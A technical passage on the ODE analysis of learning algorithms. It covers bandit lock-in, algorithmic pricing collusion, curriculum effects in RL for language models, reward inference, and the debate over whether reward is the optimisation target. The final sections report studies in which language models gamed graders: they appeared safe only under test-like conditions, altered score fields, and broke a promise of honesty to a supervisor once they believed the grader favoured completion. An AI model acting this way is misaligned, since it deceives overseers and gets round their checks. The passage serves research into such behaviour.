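where t is the number of updates times α. Starting from p = 0.5 with α = 0.1, the equation predicts p = 0.575 after ten updates. The exact average is 0.577.

*Reinforcement Learning*, a 2015 text on stochastic approximation, traces this method to Ljung and then to Kushner and co-workers. It also gives the standard result for constant step sizes: as the step size approaches zero, the learner's whole path over a fixed interval of the ODE's time t converges in probability to the path of the ODE. The result does not cover the learner's behaviour after that interval.

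Asymptotic results usually require step sizes that shrink over time. *A Unified Switching System Perspective and O.D.E. Analysis of Q-Learning Algorithms* (2019) states the usual conditions that the step sizes must sum to infinity and their squares must have a finite sum. The first condition ensures that the learner can still reach a distant solution, and the second keeps the total noise finite. Step sizes of 1/n satisfy both conditions, while 1/n² violates the first and constant step sizes violate the second.

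One also has to show that the parameters stay bounded, which is automatic for probabilities but not for value estimates. Borkar and Meyn's theorem tests this using the drift far from the origin. If h(x) is the drift, this limiting drift is the limit of h(cx)/c as c grows. The parameters stay bounded if solutions of the ODE with the limiting drift always return to zero. The diverging example of temporal-difference learning, with estimates θ and 2θ, fails the test because its drift and limiting drift are both 0.8θ, which pushes θ away from zero.

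The original theorem assumed that the noise was independent from step to step. In reinforcement learning, each state depends on the one before, so the noise at each step also depends on earlier steps. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2024) extends the theorem to this case and covers some off-policy algorithms that earlier versions did not.

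Under these conditions, the parameters approach a bounded invariant set, where solutions of the ODE can stay forever, both forwards and backwards in time. This set could be a fixed point or a cycle, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence to a point, and different runs may approach different sets. Benaïm showed further that a learner can approach a set only if it is possible to get from any point in the set to any other by following the ODE with arbitrarily small jumps. If the ODE runs from one fixed point to another and never returns, the learner can approach either point but can't keep moving between them.

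### When the steps stay constant

With a constant step size, the reward-penalty learner keeps moving around p = 2/3 forever. The distribution of p converges to a stationary distribution, which gives the long-run fraction of time that p spends in each range. An update leaves this distribution unchanged, which is enough to find its variance.

The average squared change in p is α² times 0.4 − 0.4p + 0.2p². In the stationary distribution, the spread that this noise adds must equal the spread that the drift removes. Solving for the variance of p gives

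(2/9) α / (1.2 − 0.2α)

For α = 0.1 the standard deviation is 0.14, so the learner's probability is often near 0.5 or 0.8. For α = 0.01 it is 0.04. Armstrong proves an upper bound on the variance for any two success rates, but for α = 0.1 the bound is 0.086, more than four times the exact variance of 0.019. The bell curve that Mandt and colleagues derived for minibatch noise comes from the same kind of balance.

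The average of p is exactly 2/3 at every step size because the drift is linear in p. If the drift were nonlinear, the spread of p would shift the average away from the fixed point, and solving for zero drift would give only an approximation of the average.

### A rule that can lock into the worse action

The linear reward-inaction rule differs from reward-penalty in one respect: it does nothing after a failure. Its drift is

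0.8p(1 − p) − 0.6p(1 − p) = 0.2p(1 − p)

This is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a type's share of the population grows in proportion to the share itself and to the type's advantage over the average. Here A's share is p, and its advantage over the average success rate is 0.2(1 − p).

The drift is positive whenever p is between 0 and 1, so the ODE always leads to A. On average, each update also raises the success rate. But the learner can still end up choosing B every time.

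Suppose α = 0.1 and p starts at 0.5. Each success with B multiplies p by 0.9, so ten in a row reduce it to 0.17. If the streak continues, p falls so quickly that the learner has a positive chance of never trying A again. The average squared change in p, divided by α², is p(1 − p)(0.8 − 0.2p), which also shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Both ends are therefore absorbing, and noise cannot push the learner away from the wrong one.

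In *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* (2004), Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès prove that with a constant step size, the algorithm always has a positive chance of locking into the worse action, unless that action never succeeds, and that this chance goes to zero as the step size does. For the numbers here, comparing the process with functions of the form e^(−kp) that either never rise or never fall on average gives a sharper estimate. The chance of locking into B is between 4.6% and 6% at α = 0.1, and less than one in 800 billion at α = 0.01. But with the smaller step, p takes about ten times as many updates to rise from 0.5 to 0.99 (2,300 instead of 230, according to the ODE).

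Shrinking steps don't necessarily solve the problem. Steps of n^(−0.7) satisfy both of the usual conditions, yet Lamberton and colleagues show that the learner can still lock into B. With steps of C/(n + C), the learner always ends up at A if C is at most 1 divided by B's success rate, which is 1.67 here. With any larger C, the learner can fail. Since a designer may not know B's success rate, C = 1 is the safe choice.

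It is also slow. *How fast is the bandit?* shows that increasing C speeds up convergence until C is large enough to make the learner fallible. With C = 1.5, which is still safe here, the chance of choosing B can shrink as slowly as n^(−0.3). At that rate, reducing the chance by a factor of ten takes more than 2,000 times as many updates.

In *A penalized bandit algorithm*, Lamberton and Pagès add a penalty for failure that shrinks over time. The new rule has the same limiting ODE as the original but always escapes the trap, so we can't tell from the ODE alone which of the two rules can get stuck.

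In the two-action example, reward-inaction with α = 0.1 eventually succeeds about 79% of the time, averaged over many runs, compared with 73.3% for reward-penalty. But about one reward-inaction run in 20 stays at a 60% success rate forever.

Locking in does more damage when the environment changes. Armstrong simulated a tree of learners that chose among 27 options over 200,000 rounds. The best option succeeded 97% of the time, but a different option became the best at the start of each new phase. Armstrong ran each rule as written and again with a floor that kept every probability at about 0.01 or more. The average success rates were:

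| Rule | No floor | Floor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-penalty, proportional | 0.722 | 0.801 |
| Reward-penalty, linear | 0.654 | 0.654 |
| Reward-inaction | 0.631 | 0.877 |

Reward-inaction did worst without the floor and best with it. The floor removes the absorbing states, so the learner can detect when an option it had almost stopped choosing has become the best.

### Several learners at once

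When several learners interact, each one's reward depends on what the others have learned. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) describes each learner as pursuing a moving target. Convergence proofs for a single learner no longer apply, because a learner's own state isn't enough to predict its next reward. The state of the stochastic process has to include every learner's parameters.

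Cross's learning rule extends reward-inaction to payoffs anywhere between 0 and 1 by making the step proportional to the payoff. In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) showed that the average motion of players who use this rule follows the replicator equation. They also gave conditions under which the same limit holds for a broader family of rules. When those conditions fail, they found that a second effect enters, which they call probability matching. For example, if action A succeeds 70% of the time and action B 30%, a learner using the linear reward-penalty rule settles into choosing A about 70% of the time.

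In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Suppose the player who gets the preferred outcome has a success 80% of the time, and the other player 20% of the time. Let p and q be their probabilities of showing heads. If both use reward-inaction, the drifts are

p: 0.6 p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

q: 0.6 q(1 − q)(1 − 2p)

The only equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time. But the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant along the ODE, so the players circle the equilibrium without getting closer. Starting from (0.8, 0.5), they pass through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) before returning to the start. Each update increases a player's expected success against the other's current policy, but neither player's success rate rises steadily.

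Fictitious play is a learning rule in which each player chooses the best response to the frequencies of the other's past actions. According to *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (2017), fictitious play converges to the equilibrium in matching pennies, while the replicator equation circles it.

With constant steps, the reward-inaction players eventually stop circling and each settles on one action. From any position, there is some chance that each player will keep repeating its currently more likely action and be rewarded often enough to lock into it. This chance never falls below a fixed positive minimum, so both players eventually lock in. One player then succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%. The losing player could do better by switching, but it no longer tries its other action.

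This outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies that no player can improve on alone. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) notes that researchers can't rule out such outcomes for learning automata with constant step sizes. Ianni (2011) makes a related complaint about Cross's rule, which doesn't guarantee that players learn an equilibrium even when every other action has a lower payoff.

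Rules with the same ODE can also differ greatly when steps are large. In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare three models that all approach the replicator equation as the step size shrinks. With finite steps, the models' behaviour ranges from convergence to chaos, even in symmetric games with two players and two actions.

### Pricing algorithms

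Economists have used this kind of analysis to study whether pricing software can learn to keep prices high without being told to collude. In the best-known experiment, published in 2020 as *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let Q-learning algorithms set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each algorithm chose from 15 prices, saw the previous period's prices, and received only its own profit as reward.

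The algorithms usually earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that firms would gain by moving from competition to a full monopoly. When Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price, its rival also cut its price, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The researchers interpreted this as punishment, which sustains collusion in economic theory.

In 2022, Banchio and Mantegazza proposed a simpler mechanism in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. They used a continuous-time approximation to show that the algorithms' estimates can become linked, so that the algorithms repeatedly coordinate on profitable actions even without punishment.

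For example, suppose two firms each choose a high or a low price. Each earns 2 if both choose high and 1 if both choose low. If only one chooses low, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. Each firm keeps a running estimate of the immediate profit from each price, without remembering past prices. It charges the price with the higher estimate 95% of the time and the other price 5% of the time.

While both firms favour the high price, it pays 1.9 on average and the low price pays 2.9. But the firms rarely try the low price, so their estimates of its profit rise slowly. Once these estimates exceed those for the high price, both firms switch to the low price, which now pays only 1.1. They charge it 95% of the time, so their estimates of its profit fall quickly and they soon switch back.

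If the step size is very small and the two firms' estimates stay equal, the process has an equilibrium with both estimates near 1.89. The firms then favour the high price about 94% of the time and earn 1.89 on average, although the low price earns a firm more whatever its rival charges.

The result depends on each firm updating only the estimate for the price it charged. Suppose each firm also worked out what the other price would have earned and updated both estimates equally often. The low price's average would then always be higher by 1, so both firms would settle on it and earn about 1.05. Banchio and Mantegazza identify this kind of feedback as a way to break the link. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes reported a similar contrast in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022). Algorithms that updated only the estimate for the price they had charged reached much higher prices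 than algorithms that also learned about the alternatives.

Critics also question whether the original result would carry over to real markets. In *Artificial Collusion*, also from 2022, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined how the Q-learning algorithm works and concluded that there was no immediate reason for alarm. One problem is that Calvano and colleagues' algorithms typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to converge. At one price a day, 500,000 periods would take more than 1,300 years, and even at one price a minute, almost a year. Demand and costs would have to stay the same throughout.

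Another problem is that the algorithms trained against each other. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), tested trained algorithms outside their training setting. Collusion consistently broke down, apparently because each algorithm had adapted too closely to its training partner. Restricting the algorithms' strategies made collusion more robust, so this problem may not affect every design.

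These objections apply to particular algorithms and don't show that high prices are impossible. They suggest that regulators should ask which estimates the software updates, how long it trains and which opponents it trains against. The stated objective, profit, is the same in all these experiments.

### Learning dynamics in language models

Researchers have begun to apply the same approach to reinforcement learning for language models. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) ask in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* how a model can learn long chains of reasoning when it is rewarded only for a correct final answer. Long problems should be almost impossible at first, because a model that guesses at each step almost never reaches the right answer.

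The analysed model is a transformer with a single attention layer. It starts from a given state and must apply a sequence of operations in the right order. It already knows how to perform each operation, so it only has to learn which one comes next. It is trained with REINFORCE on a mixture of short and long problems.

They prove that short problems are learnable this way, but that beyond a certain length the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small. Training on a mixture of lengths avoids this barrier, because the model learns the short problems first, which makes slightly longer ones learnable, and so on. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, because nobody has to schedule the problems by difficulty.

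A one-parameter version shows why the gaps between lengths matter. Let s be the chance of getting a single step right, set by one parameter through the usual S-shaped curve. A problem with L steps has a success rate of s^L, and its contribution to the drift is L s^L (1 − s):

| Chance of a correct step | L = 2 | L = 20 | L = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.018 | less than 10⁻¹⁸ | less than 10⁻¹⁹⁰ |
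| 0.95 | 0.090 | 0.358 | 0.0004 |
| 0.98 | 0.038 | 0.267 | 0.070 |

At the start, only the two-step problems contribute. By the time s reaches 0.95, their contribution is shrinking, but the 20-step problems have become the main contributor. If the mixture contains only lengths 2 and 200, there are no intermediate problems to contribute at that point, so progress slows until s is high enough for the 200-step problems to contribute. Their success rate then rises sharply.

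Huang and colleagues prove a similar contrast in their model. Training progresses smoothly if each length in the mixture is only a moderate multiple of the previous one, but stalls on long plateaus and then jumps if the gaps are large. They also trained models on multiplication problems with varying numbers of digits. Mixtures with closely spaced difficulties gave steady progress, while widely spaced ones led to late jumps or to plateaus that never ended.

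In this account, the expected reward is the same kind of objective throughout, and knowing it would not tell us whether training stalls. The result depends on the strong simplifications that the operations come from a special kind of mathematical group, the rest of the network stays frozen, and attention depends only on word positions. The experiments with real models support the predicted pattern but do not show that the proof applies to those models.

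### What this approach can't yet do for large networks

For a large model, even the first step is difficult. The state includes billions of parameters and usually two running averages for each. Averaging gradients over many batches at a saved checkpoint gives an estimate of the drift there, but this is only the direction of the next update. For a model with a billion parameters, the full covariance matrix of the noise would have 10¹⁸ entries.

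The theorems about long-run behaviour may also be of little use for describing an actual training run, which usually stops long before any stationary distribution could form. The data, the step size and sometimes the reward also change during training. A short-run ODE approximation suits this case better, but only if the steps are small enough.

The alternative is to find a few summary quantities that predict one another, as p does for the two-action learner. AISI lists this as an open problem because researchers observe sudden gains in capability and regular scaling laws but lack a concise theory that derives them from the individual updates. Its candidates include properties of the weight matrices and the alignment between gradients and data. For reinforcement learning, AISI also asks what the long-run states of training look like when the model's own progress changes the data it learns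 from. Armstrong's result for tree-shaped groups of learners has a similar gap, because the convergence proof for the proportional rule covers only a single learner whose options have fixed success rates. It is not yet known what happens when every level of the tree learns at once.

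## Checking a derived objective against the trained system

An analyst deriving an objective can overlook a stopped gradient or assume smaller steps than the code takes, so the objective's predictions need checking against real training runs. The two competing questions used earlier to compare p, arcsin√p and log p can serve as a test case. A model with one parameter x, between 0 and 1, has a success rate of 0.8x on question 1 and 0.6(1 − x) on question 2. Suppose the analyst has derived arcsin√p from the code and wants to rule out the other two objectives.

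### Retraining after one change

The test has four steps:

1. Before any training, write down where x should settle under each candidate objective.
2. Choose one change to the data or the code, and write down the new predictions.
3. Train several times with and without the change, using a different random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) each time.
4. Compare the results with the predictions and with the spread between seeds.

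One possible change is to replace question 1 with a harder question, on which the success rate is 0.5x. If the two maximum success rates are a and b, the arcsine objective is highest at

x = a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

The predictions are then:

| Objective | Original question 1 | Harder question 1 |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 0 |
| arcsin√p | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| log p | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The number of runs needed depends on how close the predictions are. If x varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single run can't reliably distinguish a prediction of 0.40 from one of 0.50. The average of nine runs has a standard error of 0.033, so the gap is three standard errors wide.

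The analyst can test the explanation more directly by changing the code. If GRPO's division by the standard deviation produces the arcsine objective, removing the division should move x from 0.73 to 1 on the original questions. A change that should have no effect is also useful. Doubling every reward doubles REINFORCE's updates but leaves GRPO's the same, because the standard deviation doubles too.

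### When a run misses its predicted endpoint

A run may end in the wrong place only because it was too short. Suppose x is the standard sigmoid function of its parameter, and a learner uses gradient ascent to maximise the sum of the two success rates, starting from x = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1. It passes x = 0.73 after about 210 updates, on its way to 1. A run stopped there would give the value that the arcsine objective predicts.

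Starting some runs on the other side of the predicted endpoint prevents this mistake. From x = 0.9, a learner with the arcsine objective falls towards 0.73, while a learner with the objective p keeps rising. If runs from both sides are still approaching the predicted point, they need more training. If they meet somewhere else, the derivation is wrong or leaves out something that matters, such as the step size or the noise.

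A model may also lack the capacity to reach the predicted endpoint. One can check this by training it to imitate the predicted behaviour directly. If it can't, the test needs a larger model or a simpler task. If it can, one can then resume the original algorithm from that point. Staying near the predicted behaviour supports the derivation and suggests that the earlier runs failed to find that behaviour, while steadily moving away counts against the derivation. Krueger and colleagues' unit tests for hidden incentives avoid the capacity problem by using tasks that almost any learner can represent.

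The derivation can be right even if training never gets close to the predicted endpoint. In Autor and colleagues' X-ray experiments, the formula for the best weighted prediction was correct, but networks trained on the weighted loss fell short of it. To check the derivation in such a case, one can average the update over many batches at a checkpoint and compare its direction with the gradient of the derived objective. There are enough batches if the averages over two halves of them point in nearly the same direction.

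### Reading objectives from checkpoints

Even a correct derivation may end in an expression that nobody can interpret. If the reward comes from a neural network, describing the objective as "the average score of this network" doesn't show which behaviour training will encourage. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a method that approximates such a reward by a weighted combination of a few objectives written in plain language.

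Obj-Disco uses the reward scores and a series of checkpoints from a finished training run. It builds its list one objective at a time:

1. It finds the prompts for which the objectives found so far predict the reward worst, averaged over all the checkpoints.
2. A language model reads the responses that successive checkpoints gave to these prompts and proposes descriptions of how the behaviour changed.
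3. Obj-Disco selects the proposal that most reduces the remaining error in predicting the reward.
4. Several other language models score responses using only the written description. The objective passes if their scores agree closely enough with the original scores, and if its average score follows a simple curve over training, such as a straight line or exponential levelling-off.

The main validation is a retraining test. Chen and colleagues train a new model on the derived objectives and score its responses with the original reward. Model-Fit is the new model's average score divided by that of the final model trained on the original reward. In one set of experiments, they built the reward from three known objectives and trained two language models, each with PPO and with GRPO. In another, they used reward models for summaries, dialogue, instructions and a mixture that included code and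 maths. Only Obj-Disco consistently exceeded 90% Model-Fit, averaged over six trials per setting. A simpler method, which asks a language model for all the objectives at once, sometimes came close but varied more.

A model can have a Model-Fit of 0.9 even if it achieved only half of the improvement that training on the original reward produced. This would happen if that training raised the score from 0.8 to 1.0 and the new model scored 0.9. Two models can also earn the same average reward while behaving differently. Chen and colleagues therefore asked people which of four responses was most similar to one from the original trained model. People chose the Obj-Disco model's response most often, but only 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the simpler method, 20.6% for the untrained base model and 16.7% for a third method.

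Obj-Disco may be more useful for finding unexpected objectives. Chen and colleagues trained a chatbot with a public reward model for helpfulness, and ran each method 34 times. A language model judged that Obj-Disco had found at least one undesirable objective in 20 trials (58.8%). In one trial, Obj-Disco listed more specific advice, longer responses and "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts", with weights of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.08. The simpler method found no undesirable objective in any trial. A list of 15 objectives written in advance revealed at least one in 15 trials (44.1%), and the difference from Obj-Disco could be due to chance. The intermediate checkpoints seem to help. In a comparison of four trials each, Obj-Disco found important undesirable objectives in three trials with them, but in only one when it was given just the first and last models.

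This method explains only the reward, which is one part of the algorithm's implicit objective. GRPO's division by length makes wrong answers longer even when the reward ignores length. Obj-Disco's proposer might detect the longer answers, but the selection step would keep length only if it helped to predict the reward. Finding the effect of the division still requires a derivation or a training run without the division.

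### Inferring a reward from a learner's progress

Sometimes an observer can see a learner's behaviour but not its code or rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward from behaviour, usually by assuming that the behaviour is close to optimal, which a learner's early behaviour is not. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses what an observer can infer under two weaker assumptions.

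The first assumption is that the learner's regret per step shrinks to zero in the long run. Regret is the difference between the reward the learner would have received by always taking the best action and the reward it actually received. An observer can then predict that the learner's latest action is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these predictions exceeds the learner's own regret by at most the number of states.

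The observer can't learn how much better the best action is than the others. A learner that always presses button A has no regret if A gives a reward of 1 and the other buttons give 0, but it also has no regret if every button gives the same reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of estimating the full reward function, there is some no-regret learner for which the method's total error grows in proportion to time.

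Their second assumption is that the learner's choices show how strongly it prefers each action. It chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is its current estimate of the action's reward, and these estimates approach the true rewards. The observer can then estimate the difference between two rewards as

(1/β) × log(frequency of the first action / frequency of the second)

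If a learner chooses two actions 73% and 27% of the time, the rewards differ by about 1 when β = 1, and by about 0.5 when β = 2. The observer therefore has to know β to find the size of the difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of the observer's estimates shrinks to zero if the learner's own estimates improve quickly enough and no action becomes too rare. They conjecture that an observer can also predict the learner's eventual action probabilities with a similar guarantee.

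The earlier Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume more about the algorithm and can recover a reward from a single improvement. Their learner computes the value Q of each action under its current policy π₁, including a bonus for randomness. Its next policy π₂ then chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where τ sets the size of the bonus. Inverting this step gives

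r(s, a) = τ log π₂(a | s) + γτ × the average of KL(π₁‖π₂) in the next state

When γ = 0, this is the same estimate as the one above, with β = 1/τ and apart from a constant.

The recovered reward can differ from the true one by a shaping term of the form g(s) − γg(s′), averaged over the next state s′. Over a long episode, the term's discounted sum reduces to g at the starting state, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. But the average depends on how the environment moves from state to state, so the recovered reward may favour the wrong policy if the environment changes.

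In a small grid world, Jacq and colleagues gave the observer the exact policies before and after one improvement. The learner's scores were −19.7 and 0.72, while an agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the highest score possible. They then gave the observer only samples of behaviour and the wrong value of τ (0.7 instead of 0.3), and tried learners that used other algorithms:

| Learner's algorithm | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
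|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration (as assumed) | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

Jacq and colleagues conclude that the method is fairly insensitive to the learner's algorithm. The observer did score lower than the Q-learner on average, although both scores varied by about 0.8 over ten runs. *Multiagent Learning from Learners* later extended the method so that several learners in the same game can infer each other's rewards and predict each other's next improvements.

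An observer who can see the learner's parameters can work backwards from the update rule. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) studies this case. Suppose a REINFORCE learner on the two-button machine has a step size of 0.1 and presses each button half the time, and its parameter rises by 0.025 per update on average. The expected update is 0.1 × 0.25 times the difference in payouts, so A must pay 1 more than B.

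This only works if the observer has the right update rule. In Nota and Thomas's three-step example, the code that omits the outer discount pushes the policy towards a total reward of −99. An observer who believed the learner was following the true policy gradient would infer that this policy earned the most reward.

### Preferences and irrationality

An observer who knows a learner's behaviour perfectly still cannot identify its objective if they know nothing about how it turns rewards into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a reward function R and a planner, which is any procedure that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The observer sees only the policy, which is compatible with every reward function because the planner could ignore its input and always return that policy.

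For example, a person who always presses button B might prefer B and choose well, prefer A and always choose the worst option, or have no preference and press B out of habit. Observing the person with other buttons won't separate the first two explanations, because a planner that minimises the reversed reward behaves the same everywhere as one that maximises the original reward.

An assistant that acts on the inferred reward can perform badly if it chooses the wrong explanation among these. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some compatible reward is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward.

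Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces it, makes the problem worse. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the policy. The explanation "no preferences, and a planner that returns this policy" adds almost nothing to that minimum. Neither does the trivial objective that fits any behaviour, a reward of 1 for each action the person takes and 0 for the others. A realistic account of human biases is longer, and its reversed version is about as long. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest program, and nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely.

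An observer therefore has to assume something about the agent's rationality or values that its behaviour doesn't reveal. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tests methods that infer biases with two measures. One is how well the inferred reward and planner predict a demonstrator's actions after the walls of a grid world move. The other is how much true reward an optimal planner earns when it optimises the inferred reward. An explanation that reverses both the reward and the planner would do perfectly on the first measure and terribly on the second, so good predictions alone don't show that a method has found the right preferences.

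Knowing the learning algorithm removes much of this ambiguity, because an observer can use the code in place of the unknown planner. Suppose the two-action learner from the previous section chooses A two thirds of the time. An observer who assumes that its choice probabilities are proportional to e^R would infer that A's reward is 0.69 higher than B's, although A's success rate is only 0.2 higher. An observer who knows that the learner uses the linear reward-penalty rule can instead infer that B fails twice as often as A.

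Watching a known algorithm learn can reveal more than watching it after it has finished. Failure rates of 0.2 and 0.4 lead to the same endpoint as rates of 0.1 and 0.2, but the paths differ. Starting from p = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, the average p after ten updates is 0.577 with the first pair of rates and 0.544 with the second.

Researchers know the code that trained a neural network, which helps them infer the feedback that the algorithm received. It helps less with inferring any goal that the trained system has acquired, because they usually don't know how the network chooses its outputs. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish a system's behavioural objective, which perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, from the objective that a learned optimiser uses in its own search.

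### The argument that reward is not the goal

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce such agents.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Early in training, the robot's computations concern rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen those. If it later becomes capable enough to understand the button, it will, in Turner's account, already care about clearing rubbish. It can foresee that if it pressed the button, the updates would strengthen button-pressing and it would clear less rubbish, so it has a reason not to press it. Turner expects that capable agents may also value reward somewhat, but not as their main motive.

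Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the discussion below the essay that a system that understands its situation can choose whatever it expects to earn reward. He argued that this policy will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour it. He added that limited exploration would protect the task-focused policy only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice. Steve Byrnes, another researcher, replied that other features of training, such as regularisation, could favour a policy with a slightly lower reward.

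A one-parameter model shows how much the outcome of training can depend on numbers that neither side specifies. Suppose a network follows the rule "do what earns reward" with probability q and the rule "do the task" otherwise. In 2% of episodes the first rule earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, and in the rest they earn the same. The expected REINFORCE update is then 0.02αq(1 − q), which always increases q. With a step size α of 0.1, raising q from 1% to 99% takes about 108,000 updates. If the rewards differ in 20% of episodes, it takes about 11,000, and if they never differ, the expected update is zero.

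The starting value of q matters just as much. If q starts at one in a million, the same change takes about 500 million updates, because the learner almost never tries the reward-seeking rule. Turner's argument is strongest when q starts very low, and Christiano's when earning the reward and doing the task often require different actions. Language models have probably been trained on a lot of text about tests and grading before reinforcement learning begins, which could raise the starting value. Turner says the essay does not analyse the effect of this earlier training.

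### Convergence, planning and meta-learning

Convergence theorems provide another reply. Under Turner's definition, an agent can be a reward optimiser without representing reward internally. A tabular Q-learner that satisfies the conditions for convergence will learn to skip the task whenever doing so yields more reward. Turner objects that real agents can't safely explore enough for the theorems to apply. This objection is weaker for a language model in a simulated environment that restarts after each episode, because the model can keep exploring after a mistake. However, it still tries only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of actions.

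In 2023, Turner added a note that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. Model-based methods predict the results of actions before taking them, and some search explicitly for high reward. The discussion thread *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that simulates future moves and favours those with the best predicted chance of winning. Another example is sampling several answers from a language model and returning the one with the highest reward-model score. In both cases, the maximisation is part of the program, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour.

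The same thread discusses meta-learning, in which training produces a network that can itself learn. Suppose REINFORCE trains a network to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network without inputs learns to choose left. If the designers stop training and swap the levers, it keeps choosing left forever. But if they train a network with memory on many such swaps and show it its past rewards, it can learn to switch levers after a few failures, even after training stops and its parameters are fixed.

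For example, suppose the good lever gives a reward three quarters of the time, the bad one a quarter of the time, and the network's experience implies a 1% chance that a swap has just happened. Each failure triples the odds of a swap, so five failures in a row raise them from 1 to 99 to 243 to 99, and switching becomes the better choice. A model-free algorithm has then produced a system that adjusts its behaviour to obtain reward.

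This shows that Turner's conclusion doesn't follow from the form of the outer algorithm alone. But the network may not be searching for reward, since a fixed rule to switch after five failures would produce the same behaviour. That rule is not an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, and only an examination of the network's internal computations could settle whether it follows such a rule or searches. If it does search, its outputs after training depend on its learned goal and no longer on the training algorithm's objective, although training may have selected a goal that usually agrees with that objective.

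### Experiments on reward-seeking

Ordinary performance scores are weak evidence in this dispute. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports experiments in four environments whose rewards or tests have small loopholes. Language models learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests, to exaggerate their confidence, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to alter a score field they could access. In some cases their ordinary performance score stayed the same or rose as the shortcut became more common. But a model can learn such a shortcut as a habit without considering what earns reward.

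Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models act on beliefs about reward in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and other documents that implied opposite things about what the grader rewards, then gave both copies the same task. If the copies behave differently, the belief affects what the model does. As in the retraining test, only one feature changes, in this case the model's belief.

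The prompt could have described the grader's preferences, but models often recognise such a prompt as a test. In one example, a model chose what users wanted because it predicted graders would reward that choice.

The main experiments used checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish the work only by breaking the promise. One set of documents implied that the grader rewarded task completion while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set reversed the two. The models broke their promise at these rates:

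| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If the model had weighted the grader and the leadership equally, the two columns would have been about the same. They differed by 78 percentage points at the late checkpoint, so the grader had much more influence, at least on this task.

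Højmark and colleagues' other experiments make it less likely that later checkpoints simply absorb documents better. Across 14 coding evaluations, they gave the models documents about minor matters of style, such as whether to use double quotes. The models increasingly followed the grader as training went on when the documents set it against users or developers, but their behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

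They also compared gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. Changing the grader's supposed preference shifted the original's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86. Training on one kind of cheating apparently made the model more responsive to graders in general.

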